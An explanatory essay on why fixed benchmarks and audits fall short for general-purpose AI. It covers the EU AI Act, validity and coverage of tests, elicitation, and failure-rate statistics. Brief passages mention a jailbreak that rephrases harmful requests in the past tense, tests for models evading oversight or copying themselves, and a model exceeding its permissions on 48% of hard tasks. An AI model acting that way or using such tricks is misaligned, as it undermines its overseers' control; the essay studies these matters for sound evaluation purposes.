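# The limits of fixed tests and audits for general-purpose AI, and how law can require scrutiny without fixing one method

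## General-purpose AI, evaluations, audits and the argument against narrow methods

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Because a great many products now depend on a handful of these models, lawmakers want them examined for danger and must decide what the examination consists of. They can specify a test and a pass mark, or they can require the developer to show that the risks are acceptable and let the developer and regulator work out which tests would show it. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in the policy brief *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, urged the European Union to keep narrow tests out of its AI Act, then still a draft. Whether that was good advice depends largely on what tests and audits can establish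 about a model with no fixed use.

### General-purpose and single-task models

Testing is simplest when a system does one task. A bank's credit scorer, for example, uses facts about a loan applicant to estimate how likely that person is to repay. A tester knows what goes in, what comes out and what counts as a mistake. The tester can therefore run the scorer on old loans whose outcomes the bank has recorded, without revealing those outcomes, and count the errors, first for all applicants and then for each group. People still disagree about which error rates matter most, but the disagreement is limited to one decision.

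Little of this carries over to a general-purpose model. Gebru and colleagues note that developers can adapt the same model to screen résumés, check creditworthiness or write poetry, and a mistake in a poem has nothing in common with a mistake about a loan. The AI Act defines general-purpose models by this breadth, requiring them to show "significant generality" and handle many different kinds of task competently.

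The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, then had to say which ones meet that description. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) says that the models have too many possible uses for a precise list of tasks, and that benchmarks are "too immature" to serve as reliable criteria. The office instead proposed a threshold based on the computation used in training. Under its draft, a model that can generate text or images is presumed to be general-purpose, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if its training took more than 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of calculation). The final guidelines raised the figure to 10²³, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Benchmarks still have a smaller role. In one of the office's worked examples, a model trained only on speech falls outside the presumption, but the law still covers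 it because benchmark results show that it can do about as much as a text model.

### Ways of examining a model

An evaluation is any procedure that measures a model's capabilities, behaviour or effects. A developer might count how often a half-trained model produces toxic text, or a researcher might calculate how much electricity and water a model uses. Specialists disagree on how broadly to use the term. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, draws on interviews with 16 people from companies, universities and civil society. Some used "evaluation" only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of how a product affects users and society once it is in use.

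A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The Bias Benchmark for QA, which measures stereotyping, includes a story in which a man and a woman both arrive late for a board meeting. Evaluators then ask the model who the secretary was, which cannot be determined from the story. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to "man" and "woman", and a consistent difference across many such questions is a sign of bias. Because every model gets the same questions, evaluators can compare scores between models. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that a good score does not guarantee that a model is free of bias.

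Red teaming has no fixed script, so testers try anything they can think of to make a model fail or cause harm, and adapt as they go. For example, they might reword a request that the model refuses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting harmful requests into the past tense got around a model's safety training. A red team that found this could pursue it immediately. But the findings depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has, and researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results.

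A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leading models of the time had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so those scores were a poor guide to what novices could achieve with AI in the laboratory.

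The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stalled.

An audit examines a model, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor might look for security holes in a system, or check whether a developer carried out the risk assessments its own policy requires. Checking a company's conduct depends more on records and interviews than on test scores. The term "audit" is used loosely too, and two of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees regarded evaluation as one part of an audit, while two others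 regarded audits as one kind of evaluation. Interviewees agreed more widely that an audit can cover how a company develops and governs a model, as well as the model itself.

### The 2023 brief

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft placed documentation and other duties on "high-risk" AI, and defined high risk by use. The duties therefore did not cover a model sold for no particular use, unless its developer substantially adapted it to a high-risk purpose. In 2022 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, instead wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose systems, with the Commission to fill in the details later. Developers would be exempt if they ruled out all high-risk uses in the instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. The European Parliament was still working on its position. According to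 a Council paper on the negotiations, its eventual text had a separate article on "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models.

The brief came out on 13 April 2023, during these talks. Its authors worked at the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), two research organisations critical of the large AI companies, and at Mozilla, Hugging Face and Yale, among other places. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional and individual signatories. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, lead author of one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, so support for the brief extended beyond people who dislike benchmarks.

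Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that the discussions behind the brief began before ChatGPT launched. She used "general-purpose AI" broadly, to include facial-recognition services such as Amazon's Rekognition. The EU's later definition is narrower. Under the AI Office's draft, it excludes a model that can only transcribe speech, however much computing went into training it.

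Four of the five recommendations concern who should be responsible for a general-purpose model. Gebru and colleagues wanted a broad definition of such models, and they argued that some risks originate in the model itself and that firms building products on it cannot remove them. They therefore wanted the law to cover the original developer, who should not be able to pass on responsibility with just a disclaimer. If lawmakers accept these recommendations, the developer will be responsible for the model before anyone knows how customers will use it, and someone will have to decide how to examine it at that stage.

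The fifth recommendation deals with that problem. The authors asked for rigorous validation before release, but they objected to a law that endorses narrow methods, because the outcome could be a "superficial checkbox exercise". Their main reason was that the field had "no stable 'state of the art' standard of evaluation" that captured the range of harms.

Benchmarks for older technologies such as facial recognition mostly measured average accuracy on examples that the developer had held back from training. Such an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90 of every 100 test photographs show people from a majority group, whom the system identifies correctly 99% of the time, and the other 10 show people from a minority, whom it identifies correctly 70% of the time. The overall score is 96.1%, although the system gets three in ten of the minority wrong.

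For text generation there were few agreed measures, and companies changed the criteria for success with each new model. Gebru and colleagues also doubted that better benchmarks would solve the problem, because the tasks are too general for anyone to ensure that a model works in every use. The setting matters too, since a model that a small, consenting community builds for itself spreads its harms less widely than one that anybody can use.

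There is no longer a shortage of measures. The Ada Lovelace Institute already referred to hundreds of benchmarks in 2024. But there is still no agreement on what they measure. Bengio and colleagues still describe research on suitable metrics as "immature and fragmented", and report that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability their makers say they do.

The worry about box-ticking has less support. Gebru and colleagues cite no case in which a mandatory test led companies to do the minimum. The closest they come is a comparison, under another recommendation, with the boilerplate privacy notices that companies publish under a "notice and consent" model, which usually fail to inform users about what happens to their data. The comparison is suggestive, but privacy notices differ from tests because a model can fail a test.

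The authors still supported building on standardised documentation such as data sheets and model cards, which are structured descriptions of a data set or a model. They thought regulators would be "left in the dark" without it. They also wanted suites of tests that developers could easily obtain and run, covering many protected characteristics and several types of bias, with allowance for local differences. But they insisted that filling in the documents should be "only one step in a broader evaluation process", and that civil society and independent researchers should have a say in any later standards.

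One of the authors, Mehtab Khan of Yale, gave Hendrix an example of scrutiny that doesn't involve testing the model. If lawmakers feared that a company was building a model to imitate musicians without paying them, a regulator could check where the company got its data and what licences it held.

### The argument in four premises

The following is a step-by-step reconstruction of Gebru and colleagues' case. Its last premise goes well beyond anything they defended.

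1. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so a fixed test covers only a few of them.
2. No settled method measures the harms that matter.
3. A test that lawmakers name becomes the target, and the most that anyone does.
4. Lawmakers can impose a duty that leaves the method open, and regulators can still enforce it.

The claim that a test covers too few uses is separate from the claim that its method is poor. A benchmark could measure bias in hiring perfectly and reveal nothing about medical advice, or it could cover only hiring and measure bias badly even there. Both claims could be true without giving lawmakers a reason to leave a test out. Smoke alarms are worth requiring even though they detect only one kind of danger in a house. An incomplete test does harm mainly if it crowds out better work or gives a model an undeserved reputation for safety. Experiments on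 models can't show whether companies stop at the test the law names, so the evidence has to come from how companies and regulators behave in places that have made a test compulsory.

Even if companies do stop there, defenders of an open duty still have to show that it would work better, and their argument is in some tension with itself. If no settled method measures the harms, a regulator has no settled way to tell whether the tests a company chose were good enough. Defenders can reply that it is easier to judge the evidence about one model than to write down in advance what every future model will need. Courts, for example, find drivers careless without a complete list of careless acts. The reply seems plausible, though it assumes a regulator with the staff and access to do the judging. The EU has gone some way towards an open duty. According to the European Commission, developers can follow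 an approved code of practice or show by "alternative adequate means" that they comply.

Still, there is a serious case for naming a test in law. When every developer runs the same test, a regulator can compare two models, or this year's model with last year's. Software can run many benchmarks without human help, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees valued them for their speed and scale, although one interviewee, from a developer, warned that the largest suites are slow. Companies also know beforehand what the law expects of them. The AI Office gave a similar reason for its arithmetic threshold, calling it an imperfect proxy for generality but the best metric available for legal certainty, and Bengio and colleagues note that the present lack of standardisation complicates compliance. A developer whose model fails a required test also can't get around the result by arguing that another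 method would have been fairer, whereas a developer who is free to choose the method can choose one that the model will pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the policy proposals of 2024 left room for this because they let companies select which evaluations to run.

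## Coverage and validity: what a fixed test leaves out

A test can fail on coverage or on construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property people read into its score. Gebru and colleagues' first premise, that a fixed test covers only a few of a model's uses, is about coverage. Their second, that no settled method measures the harms, is mostly about construct validity.

Suppose a developer cites a high score on a multiple-choice safety benchmark, such as SafetyBench, as evidence that its model gives safe medical advice. Most SafetyBench questions have only two options. A question in this multiple-choice format might describe someone who has taken too many painkillers and give the options of waiting, eating something or phoning a poisons service. A model that picks the phone call has recognised a safe answer in a list, but a real patient wouldn't provide a list. The patient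 might write only that their tablets aren't helping a headache, and the model would have to ask how many they had taken to find out that this is an emergency. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model would ask, and adding more questions in the same format wouldn't change that.

Suppose the developer then switches to realistic conversations and has doctors grade the model's replies. The test now measures medical advice, but if every patient in it is an English-speaking adult with a headache, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would advise a parent with a feverish baby. Adding conversations with other kinds of patients would fix this, at least in principle. Lawmakers therefore need to know whether a test is invalid or covers too little, because adding cases can fix only the second fault.

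### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Researchers were worried about validity before ChatGPT existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender, Paullada and colleagues objected that their field treated a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI, including ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a set of language tasks). Researchers took a record score as progress towards flexible, general systems, although each benchmark contained only a particular set of tasks. Alex Hanna, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the 2023 brief.

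That was a position paper, and it left open how common the problem is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For every paper, a reviewer answered a set of questions about the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims made for the results.

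Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of properties that experts define differently, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took all its questions from data that was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways its makers don't notice. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model may do well on them but fail with longer numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

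These percentages are rough. Two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still contain a valid test. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for grade-school maths, though leaked questions have probably raised scores on it. They were more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning in general. Settled methods therefore exist for some narrow skills, and Gebru and colleagues' premise is easier to defend if it is limited to harms.

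One way to check validity is to see whether benchmarks that share a label rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, but those for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content often didn't, with correlations frequently close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it chose.

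Bias may have many parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. But a test's design seems to affect its results a great deal. On BBQ, the bias benchmark with the board-meeting story, model rankings on the gender questions were closer to those on the race questions than to those on another benchmark's gender questions. In a comparison across reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that let models write freely, which is the fault in the medical example.

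BBQ's accuracy score tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. If a story doesn't say who the secretary at a board meeting was, a prejudiced model might pick the woman, but so might a model that reasons poorly and doesn't notice that the information is missing. Scores can therefore rise as models get better at reasoning, even if their prejudices don't change. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

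Checks on validity can go wrong too. A common check is to edit the questions and see whether scores change only when they should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this with five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and recorded their own mistakes. In one case they changed the labels on the answer options, but the change never reached the scoring program, so the unchanged scores would have looked like evidence of a robust benchmark. In another, their software could find an answer in only 44% of a model's responses and marked the rest wrong. This is a small case study, but nobody could have spotted either mistake from the final numbers, so a regulator that accepts such checks as evidence should also ask for the code and raw responses.

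### Which uses the tests cover

Coverage is easier to measure than validity if researchers know what people do with a model. *From Images to Tasks* (2026) compares benchmarks with real sessions for models that accept images. For each pair of skills that a task can require, its authors calculate

$$\text{coverage ratio}=\frac{\text{share of benchmark tasks that need the pair}}{\text{share of real sessions that need the pair}}.$$

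A ratio of 1 means that a pair is as common in benchmarks as in real use. The most common pair in real use, subject knowledge and writing, appeared in 8.4% of sessions but had a ratio of only 0.22, so it made up less than 2% of the benchmark tasks. Even that share overstates the coverage, because users typically supplied a document or screenshot and wanted a full report or policy, while the matching benchmark tasks required only a short answer or explanation.

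*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found a similar gap for a single subject. Climate change benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users ask for broader and more practical guidance. The user conversations it analyzed came from people who had agreed to share them and who mostly spoke English, so the true range of uses is probably wider.

However, common uses aren't necessarily dangerous, and a regulator may care more about rare disasters. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks with the risks listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capability or tendency each could reveal. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned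 unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The zero is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly nine in ten of the questions came from BBQ and MMLU, a quiz on 57 academic subjects, neither of which was designed to detect a model escaping control. Prandi and colleagues also left out more specialised tests that companies use, including a biosecurity test they found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Their result is a good reason not to accept the standard public benchmarks as proof of compliance, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these dangers.

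A model's uses are hardest to list before its release. Afterwards, the developer has records of what people asked. A Brookings commentary, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), argued that AI companies are best placed to report how people use their models, because only they hold the logs that give a broad picture. With those logs, a regulator could require tests that reflect actual use and revise them as use changes. A list of tasks written into a statute would be much harder to keep up to date.

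### The same model inside different products

A test can also leave out the conditions in which people use a model. Testers mostly send questions through an API, the channel other software uses to reach the model, while the public mostly uses a chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the chat window, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each condition, for a total of 4,812 responses.

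| Correct answers | API, no search | Chat, no search | API, search | Chat, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gap between the two routes was statistically clear only for SafetyBench, where it reversed when search was on. Search lowered accuracy in every comparison, by up to eight percentage points. If a law set the pass mark for SafetyBench at 85%, the model tested through the API would pass with search off and fail with search on.

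Asking the same question three times also produced differing answers on 6.4% to 21.2% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the condition. Even correct answers could differ in how much they explained. Without search, 39.1% of the API's responses to SafetyBench contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% in the chat window. Those API responses gave a grader no explanation to assess, although the explanation is much of what a patient would read.

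Encarnación and colleagues tested one model family on two benchmarks within a single week, so the differences may be larger or smaller for other companies' models. But one family is enough to show that a score can depend on the setting as well as the model.

The setting matters more when a company combines a model with other components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employer's mental-health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. By then the system is treating a moment of stress as a high-priority case, with a formal report on file.

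A safety test of the language model would have missed this, because the model only wrote a suitable reply to the plan it received. Testing the finished chatbot might expose the overreaction, but it wouldn't show which component caused it, and usually no single company can see all the components. Neumann and Singh offer the chatbot as an illustration and don't measure how often such chains of components go wrong. They want audits of the whole chain as well as tests of the model.

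### Whether a few tests can stand in for many

Incomplete coverage would matter much less if models that did well on one task also did well on most others. A few tests might then be enough. A driving examiner doesn't watch a learner on every road, because someone who can handle a dozen streets can usually handle others.

For capabilities, the rankings that Desai and colleagues collected support this. Models' positions on reasoning benchmarks matched their positions on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, the researchers also predicted held-back answers to individual questions, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. On a measure of predictive accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores added only 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning one,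 and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Summarising was an exception, but a handful of tests would probably be enough for a regulator that only wanted to know which of two models is more capable.

It couldn't do the same for safety. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether they also refuse harmless ones. Either test alone would give a false picture of the model. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another, so some of these tests may largely be measuring capability.

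Even a high correlation between benchmarks concerns only how models rank, and does not show whether any of them is good enough. The open models in the sample also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which probably makes abilities look more closely linked than they would among the few leading models that worry regulators most. Correlations between benchmarks also do not show what happens when people use a model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, high biology scores were a poor guide to what novices achieved.

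### Testing the model or its uses

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should generally write rules for the uses and consequences of AI rather than for the model. They argue that a general-purpose model has no single task to test against, and that its uses raise unrelated concerns. A children's story might be unsuitable for its readers, a legal draft might reveal a client's secrets, and computer code might contain a security hole. These uses share little except technical facts about the model, such as its size or the amount of computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues describe rules based on those facts as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

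Such rules also give companies a reason to change technique. Wang and colleagues point to EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted crops made with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be just as risky.

Gebru and colleagues took nearly the opposite view. They pointed out in a brief that models can produce hate speech and can memorise and repeat phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. They argued that these harms arise however other firms adapt the model and "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself".

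For hate speech, "only" is too strong. A firm can filter what its product displays, and may know better than the developer what its users would find hateful. The claim is much more convincing for memorised records. A clinic that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it doesn't know which records to look for. Its filter also doesn't protect other products built on the same model. The developer can search the data and remove the records before training, which protects all of these products.

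Wang and colleagues don't want to excuse developers from responsibility, and they accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort. They accept them only when rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Help with making biological weapons is one of their candidates, because a rule that takes effect only after someone misuses the model could come too late. Memorised medical records might also qualify, depending on how severe the harm has to be.

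So the dispute is mainly about where to place legal duties, and neither side thinks that a benchmark run on a bare model can establish that the model is safe in use. Whether it is better to test the model or the product depends on the harm. A developer can check the model once for memorised records or knowledge of pathogens, because every product built on the model inherits them. Testing whether medical advice is safe requires testing the product that gives it, with the same search tools and instructions it will have when patients use it.

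## What a test result can prove: presence, absence and prediction

Suppose a developer checks its model for knowledge of pathogens by having testers ask it how to make a virus spread more easily. If the model describes a method that works, it has the knowledge, and no later test can change that. If the answer is useless, the model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, perhaps because they worded the request badly or gave up after ten attempts, and they can't tell which from the answer alone.

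Barnett and Thiergart (2024) built a general account on this asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability (the model can do at least this much) and can assess some risks of misuse, if the testers work hard enough. But they say evaluations can't establish upper bounds, forecast what future models will do, or reliably assess the risks from a model that acts autonomously. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports most of this, though a few of their claims now look too strong.

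### What a success establishes

Lower bounds are the safest item on the list, but they are narrow. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but attackers don't choose their targets from that set, and the model might do better or worse against real targets. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that good test scores may not carry over to practical work.

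A lower bound on a model's abilities can still be enough for a regulator to act on. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, the regulator can demand protection against such break-ins without knowing what else the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart add that the protection should cover more than the demonstrated ability, although nobody can say how much more.

### How far the setup changes the score

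Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing time and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart's main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, which are errors that let a program write more data than a block of memory can hold. Project Naptime then put different software around the same model, which exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

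A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November 2026 and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested an earlier version of the model, and its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the lack of these features hurt a still earlier model,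 GPT-5.6 Sol. It lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again, and in long games it could no longer see its earliest moves.

| Model and test | First setup | Second setup | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | Surrounding software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Memory |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Memory |
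| Gemini 4 Argon, ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider's adapted setup |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | Memory |

The setup also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the standard setup, but only 2.5 points ahead when each model uses a setup adapted by its own company.

There is still a good reason to keep the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI a single approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize later decided to publish both results with clear labels, because they serve different purposes. The standard score compares models under the same conditions, and the adapted score shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs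 the adapted score at least as much as the standard one.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for better settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for promoting GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score when its standard score was 62.7%. On a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons, a developer gains from a low score, so it has much less reason to look for settings that raise it.

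Computing time can matter as much as memory. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). A model works through a problem by producing tokens, which are fragments of words, so a limit on tokens limits how long it can work. Published evaluations on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per attempt, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. They ran six models on this and four other benchmarks, and added results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks.

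Larger budgets raised scores substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and cybersecurity, but less on some other benchmarks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder problems. A test that keeps the same small budget from year to year may therefore miss more and more of what models can do. McFadyen and colleagues regard even their own results as a lower bound, because they used simple methods and didn't tailor them to each benchmark.

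In one version of the experiment, the software gave the models feedback on whether each answer was right and let them try again. Not all attackers get such quick feedback. A hacker can see immediately whether an attack has worked, but someone following advice on growing a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out. Testers therefore have to match the feedback, as well as the budget, to the danger they are assessing.

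*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't specify the elicitation, such as the tools and computing budget used, applies only to the configuration tested. If a law names a test and sets a pass mark without specifying these, developers can influence the result by choosing them. If the law does fix them, the test will probably understate the abilities of later models.

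### Whether testers can do better than attackers

Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse, because testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it can do. This means they have to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further) on the dangerous task. They will probably do better than amateurs, but may not match a government's specialists. If someone steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune the model themselves and testers lose most of their advantage.

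Barnett and Thiergart thought that testing in 2024 fell well short of this standard. At least one developer has since written the principle into its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's framework, under which elicitation resources should match those of the attackers the company is worried about. The framework lists fine-tuning, teams of several agents and whichever tools help most. The reviewers gave it 75% on this criterion and complained that the company hadn't specified what resources it assumed attackers would have.

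Practice varies much more. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic had used versions of its model without the usual refusals in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind had allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI listed several methods but, for some of them, didn't specify which evaluations had used them. The comparison found no methods reported by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

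These five companies may have done work that they didn't report. But three of the models (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6) have weights that anyone can download and fine-tune. Their developers have the strongest reason to test what the models can do after fine-tuning, because they can't take the weights back once they've released them.

### How much a clean record rules out

Some dangers depend on how often a model fails. A medical chatbot may be able to give the right dose of a drug and still occasionally give the wrong one. Testers can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate even if they never see a failure.

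If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is exactly 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean record less likely than that:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies outside AI. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on searching databases, uses it to estimate how many records match a description when a sample contains none. At the paper's 90% confidence level, the upper bound falls to about 2.3/n.

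After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% ceiling on the failure rate is 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to estimate incidents, so a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number could be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two. To bring the ceiling down to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

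A reported rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If a zero like this comes from 50 trials, the true rate could still be almost 6%. With 1,000 trials, it could be up to 0.3%.

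How many trials are enough depends on what is at stake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out the decision as follows. Let $L$ be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before any testing, that the model is unsafe. Release is justified once those odds have fallen to $1/L$ or less, so the test results have to multiply them by no more than

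$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

A regulator might consider an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay and start from even odds that the model is safe, which makes $\tau$ equal to 1/100. By the paper's calculation, justifying release would then take at least 915 clean trials if an unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 uses, 9,204 if once in 1,000, and 92,097 if once in 10,000. Testers can already run 915 trials comfortably, but not 92,097.

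### When the trials don't resemble real use

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. Someone testing a credit scorer can roughly meet these assumptions by randomly sampling past applications. Nobody testing a general-purpose model has a list of future uses to sample from.

More trials don't solve this. Let $s$ be the share of real use that is unlike anything in the test. In the worst case the model fails every time in that share, so the ceiling on the overall failure rate is

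$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n} + s.$$

If 1% of uses are untested, 1,000 clean trials put a ceiling of about 1.3% on the overall failure rate. Thirty million clean trials lower that ceiling only to about 1%, because none of them covers the untested uses.

It is also easy to overestimate how many independent cases a test contains. The accelerated stress tests sent 90 prompts to each model repeatedly, for 9,000 responses in all. Repetition is a good way to find a prompt that fails one time in fifty. But if all 9,000 responses had been safe, it would be a mistake to put $n$ = 9,000 into the rule of three and report a ceiling of 0.03% on the failure rate in general use. The test covers only 90 of the prompts people might type, so even if those were selected at random, the ceiling would be about 3.3%.

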